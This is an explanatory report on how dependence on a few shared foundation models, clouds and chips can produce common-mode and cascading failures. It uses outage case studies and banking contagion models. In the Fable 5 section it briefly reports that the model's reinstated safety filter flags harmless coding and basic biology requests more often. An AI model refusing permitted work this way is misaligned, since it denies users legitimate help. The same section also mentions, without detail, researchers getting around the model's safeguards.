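# Modeling cascading failures when many sectors depend on a few shared foundation models

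## What does it mean for many sectors to share one AI model?

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and other organisations use or adapt for many different tasks. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Training one takes more money, computing power and expertise than almost any hospital, bank or utility has, so these institutions mostly rent access to a model that someone else trained. Financial institutions often have to choose between one of these models and no generative AI (software that produces new text, images or code), according to *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. Because few companies can train the leading models, institutions with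 nothing else in common, such as a children's hospital and a currency trader, can depend on the same one and may fail together if it fails.

A provider is an organisation that supplies a model or its hosting to others. A user institution is a hospital, bank, utility or agency whose work depends on the model. The institution's software uses the model through an API (application programming interface), the set of rules by which one program sends requests to another and receives answers. An endpoint is the specific model version or service that the software calls through the API.

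Some organisations train a foundation model further for a narrower job, such as reading insurance claims. The resulting model, called a fine-tune, keeps most of the original's behaviour, which can include its mistakes. According to *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), one reason mistakes can persist is that an insurer's own sample of claims may be too small to correct a false association the model learned earlier, especially where claims are rare.

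### From the ward to the chips

A hospital may use a tool that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. A phone records the conversation and sends the audio to the application maker, the company that sold the hospital the tool. The application maker's software turns the speech into text, or passes the audio to a specialist firm that does. It then adds instructions about the form the note should take and sends the text and instructions to an endpoint, where the model provider's software runs the model on them. The model runs on specialised chips, usually in a cloud company's data centre. The draft returns by the same route, and the doctor reads, corrects and signs it. The hospital may have a contract with only one of these companies.

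A real tool may depend on a shared model for only some of its features. OpenAI (2026) names Abridge and Ambience, which make clinical documentation tools, among thousands of organisations that have set up its API to support compliance with American health-privacy law. According to *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5* (Asawa, Sanders and Gupta, 2026), Abridge trains many models on its own data and uses foundation models such as GPT-5.5 to power other features. An outage at OpenAI might therefore disable some of Abridge's features and leave others running, and a hospital would have trouble predicting which.

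Many hospitals share the same application, so they depend on one company regardless of which model it uses. Abridge expected its tool to support more than 80 million conversations between patients and clinicians in 2026, across 250 large American health systems.

### Five layers, and where they meet

The Financial Stability Board divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers. Two institutions that buy from different suppliers can still share a dependency at any of these layers.

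| Layer | What it supplies | How two institutions could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The chips that train and run models | A bank and a power company use different clouds, and both clouds use one designer's chips |
| Computing infrastructure | Mainly cloud services | Two hospitals buy different note-taking tools, and both application makers rent from one cloud company |
| Training data | The text, images and records from which models learn | Two developers train rival models on much the same web pages, and both models learn the same error |
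| Pre-trained foundation models | The large models that others use or adapt | An insurer and a tax office buy unrelated products that call the same model |
| User-facing applications | The products that staff work with | A clinic and a hospital buy from different software houses, and both resell one note-taking tool |

Actual supplier lists show the same pattern. Tandem Health, a medical note-taking company, publishes a list of the firms that handle personal data for it. That list, *Sub-Processors*, includes Microsoft Azure for both cloud hosting and AI models, and Eleven Labs for converting speech to text. Corti, another healthcare AI supplier, develops its own speech-recognition models, but in August 2026 it also listed Azure as its cloud host. A hospital that kept one company's product as a backup for the other's would have a second application and a second speech system, but both products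 would depend on Azure.

Whether a fault affects both companies depends on where in Azure it occurs, though. Tandem Health keeps its Azure data in the European Union, while Corti's list covers its American service. A fault confined to one region's data centres would probably affect only one of them, but a fault in something Azure runs for all its regions could affect both. Anyone modeling shared failure therefore has to specify which part of the cloud the companies share.

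Organizations that use rival models can still depend on the same cloud provider. Until April 2026, developers had to go through Microsoft's cloud for most OpenAI services. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reports that a revised deal with Microsoft then opened the way for OpenAI to offer its models on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic already sold Claude there, as well as through Google and Microsoft. So a bank that uses Claude and a utility that uses GPT can now both depend on Amazon.

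Two banks can also share a model without sharing a cloud. If they reach Claude through different clouds, an outage at Amazon might stop only one of them, but a flaw in Claude would affect both. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia and presents this variety as a source of resilience for its customers. The variety is reasonable protection against trouble with one kind of chip, but it doesn't protect against a defect in the model, because the same model runs on all of them.

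A single company can also operate in several of the five layers. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, used a language model to classify the business descriptions that listed American AI giants file with their regulator. In the early 2000s, each firm operated in two of the five layers on average. More recently, the average has been three to four, and some firms operate in all five. When one company supplies the cloud, the chips and the model, a dispute with that company or a failure inside it can remove all three at once. Tandem Health is a small example, since it lists Azure as both host and model supplier.

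An institution can avoid part of this dependence by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its learned parameters, and running it on its own machines. The Financial Stability Board notes that this reduces dependence on particular providers. The institution no longer needs an API or a cloud service to reach the model. However, it still shares any flaws in the model with everyone else who downloaded it, and it may have no contract under which to demand a repair.

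### Silence and error

A shared model can fail in two ways. An availability failure occurs when the model stops answering or its provider withdraws it. For example, doctors whose note-taking tool depends on the model would see an error message and have to type their notes themselves. An integrity failure occurs when the model keeps answering but its answers are wrong, biased or tampered with. The same tool might produce notes on time and in the usual layout, but record some doses in the wrong unit for days.

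A wrong dose from an AI model is harder to notice than an error message. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that the rules on operational resilience in British finance (the ability to keep important services running through disruption) do little to catch wrong outputs. Those rules require a firm to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption to a service that it can accept, and firms tend to express it as a length of time.

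Shelby gives the example of a lender that moves gradually into a new group of customers. Its credit model scores every application within the time allowed, and every availability measure stays normal, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. Because the service never goes down, it doesn't breach a tolerance set in hours of outage. Engineers call it a grey failure when a component is neither working properly nor plainly broken. Shelby calls grey failure the normal case for AI. That may be right, but Shelby supports the claim with reasoning and stylised examples, without a count of incidents.

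A provider can cause such a drift without announcing it. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* points out that the provider of a proprietary model can change how much computation goes into each answer while keeping the same version name. An insurer's earlier tests may then overstate the quality of the service it now gets. If the insurer uses one model for both pricing and reserving (estimating what it will still have to pay on past claims), an update can shift both calculations at once. Calculations at other insurers that use the same service could shift that day too.

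The two kinds of failure also need different backups. Any second model can cover an outage if it does not depend on the part that broke. When a model gives wrong answers, somebody first has to notice, and the replacement must not have the same defect. Even a model from another company may well have it. The insurance paper suggests keeping a fallback that does not use the foundation model at all, such as a loss model fitted only to the insurer's structured records.

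### Failing together

Many institutions can fail at once for two different reasons. In a common-mode failure, they fail because they share a component, and no institution causes another's trouble. For example, an endpoint goes down and three hospitals in one city lose their note-taking tool. In contagion, the failure or distress of one institution causes that of another. For example, one hospital falls so far behind that it turns ambulances away, and a nearby hospital fills up and cancels operations, even if it doesn't use AI. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which earlier ones cause later ones.

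The two can happen together, which is worse than either alone. If the endpoint slows all three hospitals, none has room for the patients the others turn away.

Common-mode failure and contagion can look alike because both can make many institutions fail at around the same time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a common weakness from disruption that spreads between services, and warns that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. Predicting a common-mode failure requires knowing which institutions share a component, while predicting contagion requires knowing which institutions depend on which others and how much distress would make the next one fail. If three hospitals fail at nine o'clock because they share a model endpoint, an analyst who infers that the trouble spread from one to the next would look for links between the hospitals and miss the shared endpoint.

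### The view from inside one hospital

Suppose each of those three hospitals loses its tool on one day in a hundred. If they use separate models that fail independently, all three lose it on the same day about one day in a million, or once in 2,700 years. If they all depend on one endpoint and its failures are the only cause of outages, they lose it together on one day in a hundred, or between three and four times a year.

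A risk manager at one of the three hospitals cannot tell the harmless arrangement from the dangerous one using the hospital's own logs. In both cases, the logs show the tool down three or four days a year. The arrangements differ only in what happens at the other two hospitals on those days.

The risk manager could try to work it out from contracts, but would soon run out of information. Tandem Health is open about its suppliers, yet the entry for Azure on its list is just "AI models", with no model name or version. The list wouldn't be expected to cover chips, because its purpose is to show who handles personal data. Regulators call a supplier's supplier, however far down the chain, an nth party. The Financial Stability Board counts nth parties among the hardest exposures to assess, because the chains are complex and financial institutions have limited ability to monitor AI firms. Even if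 a hospital traced its own chain to the end, it would not know what suppliers a neighbouring hospital depends on.

Shelby also concludes that the financial sector can acquire a dependency that no single firm can detect or remove on its own. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a population of financial institutions whose AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, all call one foundation-model API. In the model, the risk to the system rises as reliance becomes more concentrated, and no dependent institution can fix the problem alone because it lies in the API they share. The parameters are illustrative, so the paper makes an argument about the structure of the risk but does not estimate its size.

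How much harm a shared model's failure causes also depends on criticality and substitutability, so shared dependence alone does not amount to a systemic danger. Criticality is how badly an institution's essential work suffers if a service fails. Substitutability is how quickly, and with what loss of quality, the institution can replace the service. A hospital loses some time if its doctors can still type notes when the service fails, but it may lose more if it has let that older way of working lapse. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board judged that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously, with apparently limited use so far in critical functions.

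Banking researchers have faced a similar difficulty. A bank knows who it has lent to but usually not who its borrowers have lent to, so it cannot tell from its own books how far a distant default would spread. Researchers built methods that use a map of the debts between banks to compute the losses at other banks when one fails. It is unclear whether those methods can quantify the risk that users of a shared AI model fail together. Shelby lists a related task, relating one firm's assessment of how well it could replace a model to the correlation across its sector, as an open problem. The banking methods may not transfer, because losses can spread through a debt between two banks, whereas two hospitals that call the same endpoint owe each other nothing. Most of the evidence also comes from finance, with much less for hospitals, power and water.

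## What has happened when a shared system failed?

Shared software has failed on a large scale several times since 2024. The best-documented cases involve security software and cloud hosting, not AI models, but hospitals, banks and public agencies depended on these systems much as they would on a shared AI model. Researchers and the companies recorded when each system broke and how long the repair took, and no one has such records for most AI services.

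### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent millions of Windows machines an update with a programming error, and the machines that installed it crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that airlines cancelled thousands of flights, some factories and ports shut briefly, and large banks, US federal systems and emergency services in several countries had trouble.

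The CrowdStrike update reached every machine almost at once because it was sent automatically over the internet. The repair could not be sent that way, so somebody had to go to each affected computer, and many organisations needed hours or even days to recover. An AI provider can usually reverse a bad update centrally, because the model runs in a data centre and the institution using it has nothing to reinstall. A bad model update could therefore probably arrive about as fast as CrowdStrike's did, but the disruption would probably be shorter.

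Tully and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals from the outside to detect ransomware attacks, so they had data from two weeks before the update to two weeks after it. The 2,232 hospitals in their study all used patient-record software from Epic. Every three hours, the researchers probed each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many responded. They treated a hospital as disrupted if the count differed from its usual level by at least two standard deviations. They also checked every two and a half hours whether the hospitals' public interfaces for exchanging patient records responded.

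The address scans and interface checks together detected disruption at 759 hospitals, or 34%. The scans alone identified 460 of these, the checks alone identified 206, and both methods identified the other 93. Because the overlap was so small, each method evidently missed many affected hospitals, and the true number may be higher. Ordinary outages explain little of the disruption, at least for the interfaces, because the checks found about six outages a day before the update and 128 on the day of the update.

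The researchers then tried to identify the purpose of 1,098 disrupted services. They judged that 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and systems for viewing scans. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The rest, more than half, were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify, and included donation pages and test systems.

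Most outages were short. The journal's correction, *Errors in Results* (2025), lists 321 services (58.1%) as restored within six hours and 43 (7.8%) as out for more than 48 hours. Those percentages imply a total of about 553, the number of hospitals the address scans flagged, so the figures probably count hospitals, not services. The median outage for the record interfaces was 5.1 hours.

None of this measures harm to patients. An external scan cannot show whether staff had a workaround, and Tully and colleagues did not have clinicians at each hospital to confirm what had stopped.

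Nearly all of the failure was common-mode, since each crashed computer had received the same faulty file. But there was at least one route for contagion. Several of the largest American laboratory companies had delays or could not process results, so a hospital with no crashed computers might still have waited for blood tests. The scans would have missed that because the hospital's own systems would have responded normally.

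### Two cloud outages in 2025

The clearest record of a cascade concerns a failure within one cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong on 19 and 20 October 2025 in the company's data centres in northern Virginia. Many other AWS services rely on DynamoDB, a database. Programs find it by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS kept that entry current with three copies of an updating program, each in a separate location so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

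One copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old version of the entry over a newer one. Another copy was clearing out old versions at that moment and deleted this one, even though it was now in use. This left the entry blank, so programs could no longer find the database. AWS had installed the extra copies for safety, and the fault came from how two of them interacted.

Engineers restored the entry at 2:25 in the morning Pacific time, two hours and 37 minutes after the fault began, but the disruption went on for almost 12 hours more:

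- The system that manages AWS's physical servers had relied on DynamoDB to keep track of them. When the database came back, it tried to re-register a huge number of servers at once and fell so far behind that it stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this.
- Once new virtual servers could start again, a backlog delayed their network settings.
- Automatic health checks tested some of these servers before the settings had arrived, judged them faulty, and took working capacity out of service. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal.

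The original fault accounts for less than a fifth of the total time, so the time needed to fix it would have been a poor guide to the length of the outage. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Amazon, puts the whole disruption at over 15 hours.

The failure in Virginia also stopped customers of Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, from using one common kind of login for about an hour and a half, wherever in the world their data was stored. A defect in Redshift was sending a lookup to Virginia. A hospital would be unlikely to find such a link in a list of suppliers, since AWS itself describes it as a defect.

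Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, logged more than 6.5 million reports affecting over 1,000 companies, according to MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem*. Those affected included Lloyds Banking Group and the British tax authority. The Paypers (2025) also lists the trading services Coinbase and Robinhood, and the AI search company Perplexity, whose customers were one step further from the fault. Complaints indicate how many people noticed an outage but are a poor measure of its cost.

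A month later, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic between websites and their visitors, had an outage. On 18 November 2025, ThousandEyes (2025) saw a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it monitors start returning errors within minutes. The problem came from a system that uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a bot. After a change to database permissions, a file that feeds this model grew past its size limit, and Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed when it read the file. Service had mostly recovered by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the errors began, and fully recovered by 17:06, according to a summary of the company's own account by stas-in-ops (2025).

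dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT among the services affected, along with X and Spotify. Cloudflare neither trains nor runs OpenAI's models, yet its failure was enough to keep people from reaching them. Its engineers also lost time at the start. As Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reports, they first took the problem for an attack.

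### Three chatbots on one morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had trouble within the same few hours. SpaceXAI's Grok failed first, at 6:30 a.m. Pacific time, and stayed down for three and a half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times for the other two. Claude's website, API and coding tools had errors until 9:16. A routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT from 7:43 until a fix at about 8:17, and OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors.

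Outages at any one of these services are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* put the overlap at 93 minutes. That is the time from 7:43, when ChatGPT's routing error began, to 9:16, when Claude recovered, so eWeek seems to have counted ChatGPT as impaired throughout. If only the routing error counts, the overlap is 34 minutes.

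The Claude and Grok failures could plausibly have shared a cause. SpaceXAI blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. ITPro had reported in May that Anthropic was renting all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in that city. Anthropic attributed Claude's problems to infrastructure but did not say whose. It also rents computing from Amazon, Google and others, so a failure in Memphis might not have been enough to cause errors across several Claude models.

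ChatGPT's outage is harder to link to the others. Some people on X suggested that users shut out of Grok and Claude had crowded onto ChatGPT, which would be contagion through demand. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention extra load. Hourly traffic figures would test the idea. A surge before 7:43 would support it, while a later surge could explain only the second spell of errors. The answer matters to any institution that plans to switch to a rival's model during an outage, because many others may switch at the same time.

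Coincidence is also possible, but its likelihood depends on how often each service has a bad morning, which none of these reports gives. If each service independently had one every ten days on average, all three would have one together about every 1,000 days, or a little under three years. If each had one every 30 days, the wait would be about 74 years. Xinhua concluded that public information had not confirmed a common cause, and eWeek noted that none of the companies had linked the incidents.

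### A model withdrawn by order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable in June 2026 without any technical fault. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying either version to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

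Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned the next day.

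Some of the usual protections against outages did not help here. A bank that reached Fable 5 through both Amazon and Google would have lost it on both, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in the report, but this fix could not end the outage because customers still had to wait for the government. The suspension lasted about 30 times as long as the AWS outage.

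Most users moved to Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model that the order did not affect. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. The data came from GitHub, where programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests. Among these developers' pull requests that named a Claude model, the share naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9% during the suspension, when 74.6% named Opus 4.8.

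Hua then compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the effect could easily be zero. The developers did not slow down during the suspension either, opening 4.8 pull requests a day each before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

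This is good evidence that these developers could substitute one model for another with little loss, but it should not be extended to hospitals. The measure had little room to move, because 92.7% of the developers' pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of the requests themselves. It also would not show whether a developer had worked two extra hours to reach the same result. The replacement was also about as convenient as possible, since it came from the same company and worked in the same tools.

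The bigger problem is that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so no institution had time to reorganise its work around the model or let an older way of working lapse. Removing a model that clinics had used for three years might have quite different effects, and what happened in June 2026 is not evidence about them.

An earlier ban went further by removing a whole service. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the output of Italian GitHub users fell by around 50% in the first two business days, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Hua cites later work that found no overall change for experienced developers. Both findings can be true if the drop was brief or mainly affected beginners.

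Security teams complained the loudest in June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 100 executives told the government that it had taken the best models away from defenders. The complaint is reasonable, but it comes from interested parties, and the article does not estimate how many flaws defenders missed as a result.

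Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about coding and about basic questions in biology. An institution that had tested Fable 5 in early June would have needed to test it again in July. In the two weeks after the model's return, only 26.9% of the pull requests in Hua's group named Fable 5.

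### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 could easily be taken for a cascade, though it may not have been one. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe the sequence in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. On Friday 13 November, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. The same day, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation authority, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. On Monday, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments, and United Airlines also had an outage. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages on Tuesday.

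The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link, and the companies agreed. Microsoft blamed a failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites another journalist's view that the cluster of outages was probably a "lumpy coincidence".

Some of these failures may still have had botched security patches in common. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team said such patches had played a part at the NSA and in that week's banking outages, which also affected Bank of America and Wells Fargo. AI models now find software flaws faster than staff can test the repairs. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own employees patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, and had hired 1,000 contractors to help.

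If that account is right, the institutions were all rushing to change their software at the same time and for the same reason, but no institution's failure caused another's. Officials could therefore truthfully deny a link. A map of customers and suppliers would not have shown this common cause, because the institutions shared a deadline but not necessarily a supplier. The account covers only part of the cluster. JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

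### Wrong answers

All of these events were availability failures, so they provide little evidence about how a large integrity failure of a shared model would unfold. They also provide little evidence about power and water companies, which the accounts barely mention.

Small integrity failures did occur inside the larger outages. While Cloudflare's newer software was crashing, its older software gave every request a bot score of 0, so the score no longer separated people from bots. AWS's support website moved to another region as planned, but a system that holds account information began returning invalid answers, and the website locked out legitimate customers. AWS had built a way to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but the system was still responding, so the bypass was not triggered. Similarly, a hospital that switches to its backup model only when the first one stops answering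 would not switch if the first one gave wrong answers.

The closest case in this record to an integrity failure of a shared AI service is minor. Hua mentions a quality problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that affected two versions of Claude from 16 to 20 April 2026. Hua suggests it may explain why slightly fewer pull requests went through after one model's release, but does not estimate how much faulty work it produced.

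It is hard to know whether larger failures of this kind have been rare or have gone unnoticed, because status pages, complaint sites and scans like those of Tully and colleagues mostly detect services that stop or return errors.

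## How do banking researchers model the spread of losses?

Banking researchers have also had few large failures to learn from, partly because governments tend to rescue a big bank before it can bring down others. Upper (2007), in *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, cites a count of 104 bank failures, mainly of large banks, and almost three quarters of them involved a bailout. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the bailouts, researchers take banks' balance sheets, suppose that one bank makes a loss, and calculate what the others would lose.

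A bank's assets are what it owns, including loans it has made, and its liabilities are what it owes. The difference is its capital, which belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. A bank with assets of 100 and liabilities of 95 can lose 5 before its creditors lose anything. If it loses more, it cannot repay its debts in full, and its creditors bear the rest of the loss.

### Clearing the debts

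If A cannot pay B in full, B may be unable to pay C. If C in turn owes money to A, then what A can pay depends partly on what A pays. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to work out all the payments together. Each bank pays its debts in full if it can. If it cannot, it hands over everything it has, its owners get nothing, and its creditors share the money in proportion to their claims. For bank i, the payment is

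pᵢ = min( Lᵢ , eᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ )

In this equation, each bank pays the lesser of what it owes and what it has. Bank i pays pᵢ in total and owes Lᵢ. Its outside assets, eᵢ, are everything it has except its claims on other banks in the system. The share of bank j's debts owed to bank i is aⱼᵢ, so the sum is the money that bank i receives from other banks.

Suppose bank A owes bank B 10, B owes bank C 10, and A, B and C have outside assets of 12, 3 and 5. Now suppose A loses 8 of its outside assets.

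| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assets before the loss | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Due from another bank | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Owes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Capital before the loss | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Pays after the loss | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Capital after the loss | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A has 4 left and pays all of it to B. B adds its own 3 and pays 7 to C, which expected 10. A's owners absorb 2 of the loss, B's owners absorb 3, and C absorbs 3. C never lent to A, yet it loses more than A's owners do. These losses add up to 8 because the model only distributes the loss and leaves out things that would increase it, such as legal fees or assets that a failing bank sells too cheaply.

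Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, even when the debts run in a circle. One way to see why is to assume at first that every bank pays in full, then correct the figures in rounds. In the first round A can pay only 4, while B, which still counts on 10 from A, would pay 10. In the second round B counts on 4 and pays 7, and after that nothing changes. In any system, payments can only fall from one round to the next, because a bank that receives less never pays more, and they cannot fall below zero, so they settle toward fixed amounts. These amounts satisfy the equation because a small change in what a bank receives makes only a small change in what it pays.

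In odd cases, the model can have more than one answer. If two banks owe each other 10 and have no other assets, it is consistent for both to pay 10 or for both to pay nothing. Eisenberg and Noe excluded such cases with a mild condition. A later paper with the same main title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), instead assumes that payments cannot start without some outside cash, and proves that every system then has exactly one answer.

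In the A, B, C example each bank owes everything to one other bank, which makes contagion look easier than it usually is. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) gives a more typical case. A bank at the center of a network has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to households and firms and 10 to each of four smaller banks, so it has capital of 10. Each smaller bank has capital of 5. If the bank at the center loses 80, it has 70 to cover debts of 140, and every creditor gets half. Each smaller bank loses 5 and just survives. The smaller banks would fail only if the bank at the center lost more than 80, which is over half its outside assets, because households and firms absorb most of the shortfall.

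### Furfine's rounds of default

A simpler method, which Craig Furfine introduced, fixes in advance how much a lender loses when its borrower fails. Upper sets it out in three steps:

1. Assume that one bank fails.
2. Multiply every other bank's loans to it by an assumed loss rate. Any bank that loses more than its capital fails too.
3. Add up each surviving bank's losses on all the failed banks and check again. Stop when a round produces no new failures.

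The results depend heavily on the assumed loss rate. If A fails in the example above and the rate is 5%, B loses 0.5 and survives. If the rate is 60%, the share of its loan that B lost under the clearing model, B loses 6 and fails, and C then loses 6 as well. The clearing model put C's loss at only 3, because B could still repay 70% of its debt. Furfine's method cannot account for this difference in repayment when it applies the same rate to every failed bank.

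Furfine (1999), in *Interbank Exposures*, tried the method on American banks, using records from the Federal Reserve's payment system for February and March 1998. The records did not identify which payments were loans, so Furfine looked for matching pairs of payments. If one bank sends another $10 million on Tuesday and gets back $10,001,527.78 on Wednesday, it has almost certainly made an overnight loan at 5.5%. Furfine used these pairs to work out who lent to whom among 719 banks, which held over 70% of the assets of American commercial banks.

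Furfine then assumed the failure of the bank that had borrowed the most. With a loss rate of 40%, typical of earlier American bank failures, between two and six other banks failed, depending on the day. Together they held at most about 0.8% of all commercial bank assets. A second round of failures was rare and never involved more than one bank. With a loss rate of 5%, no other bank failed. Even if lenders recovered nothing, at most 21 other banks failed, holding just under 3.5% of assets.

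These overnight loans were only about 14% of the banks' recorded exposures to one another, and Furfine called the results a lower bound. Studies that covered more kinds of lending found more contagion in some countries. According to Upper's survey, the worst cases involved the failure of banks with 16% of total assets in Italy and Britain and 20% in Belgium, while studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little contagion. In Germany the figure was about 76%, but it fell to 15% once the researchers allowed for German banks' guarantees from the state and each other.

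Much of this variation may come from the assumptions. Many of the researchers knew only each bank's total lending and borrowing, so they assumed that banks spread their lending as evenly as possible. In a comparison with actual Italian loans, this assumption understated contagion at low loss rates and overstated it at high ones. The simulated banks also do nothing as trouble approaches, whereas a real bank would try to get its money back. It seems fair to conclude, as Upper does, that the simulations can indicate whether contagion is possible and which banks matter most, but are much less reliable for testing what would happen in a crisis.

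### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

It isn't obvious whether more lending between banks makes a banking system safer. Allen and Gale (2000) found that a system of four banks was sturdiest when every bank had claims on every other, because each bank then takes only a small part of any loss (described in Gai and Kapadia, 2008, *Contagion in Financial Networks*). When a bank owes money to only a few others, the loss from its failure falls on those few and can make them fail too.

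Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that this holds only for small losses. An example with invented numbers shows why. Four banks each have outside assets of 24 and owe 20 to depositors, whom they must pay first. Each also owes 15 to other banks and is due 15 from other banks, so each has capital of 4. One of them then loses either 10 or all 24 of its outside assets. The clearing rules give the number of banks that cannot pay their debts in full:

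| Who owes whom | One bank loses 10 | One bank loses 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank owes 5 to each of the other three | 1 fails | All 4 fail |
| The banks form a ring, and each owes 15 to the next | 2 fail | All 4 fail |
| The banks form two separate pairs, and each owes 15 to its partner | 2 fail | 2 fail |

After a loss of 10, the stricken bank uses up its capital and falls 6 short of what it owes. If it has three lenders, they lose 2 each and survive, but a single lender in the ring loses all 6 and fails. After a loss of 24, the stricken bank pays other banks nothing. Three lenders then lose 5 each, which is more than their capital, so all of them fail even though they share the loss.

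The separate pairs save two banks from the large loss, but the depositors of the bank that is hit lose 16 in that arrangement and only 8 in the other two, because fewer banks absorb the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally, for banks of equal size, that evenly spread links are the safest arrangement when the loss is below a certain size, and that a system whose parts are only weakly linked is safer when the loss is larger. In their model, banks can also cash in long-term investments early, which this example leaves out.

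### Threshold cascades

Four banks are few enough to work through by hand. Gai and Kapadia looked at large networks with randomly placed loans, and separated the chance that one failure starts a cascade from the damage if it does. In their basic model each bank divides its lending to other banks equally among its borrowers, and loses the whole loan when a borrower fails. A bank fails when

failed borrowers ÷ all its borrowers > its capital ÷ its total lending to banks

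For example, suppose a bank has capital of 5 and has lent 24 to other banks. If it has lent 6 to each of four banks, the failure of any one would bring it down. Gai and Kapadia call such a bank vulnerable. If it has instead lent 3 to each of eight banks, it can survive one failure but not two.

A single failure can start a large cascade only if vulnerable banks form a large connected group. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) explains how this depends on the average number of links per bank. When banks have very few links, many are vulnerable, but they sit in small separate clusters, so a failure stays local. With somewhat more links, the clusters join up and large cascades become possible. With many more, each loan is so small that few banks are vulnerable, and those few are too scattered to pass a failure along.

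In the region just before cascades disappear altogether, most failures do not spread. But once a cascade starts, banks with many borrowers begin to lose several of them at once, and almost the whole system can fail. Gai and Kapadia, writing in March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers failed, call this "robust-yet-fragile". A system's record of surviving shocks is therefore poor evidence that it will survive the next one, because an equally large shock in a different place can have a very different result.

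Unlike random networks, real banking networks usually have a few heavily connected banks and many with only a few links. Caccioli reports simulations in which this structure made the system sturdier when a randomly chosen bank failed, but more fragile when one of the most connected banks failed.

### Banks that hold the same assets

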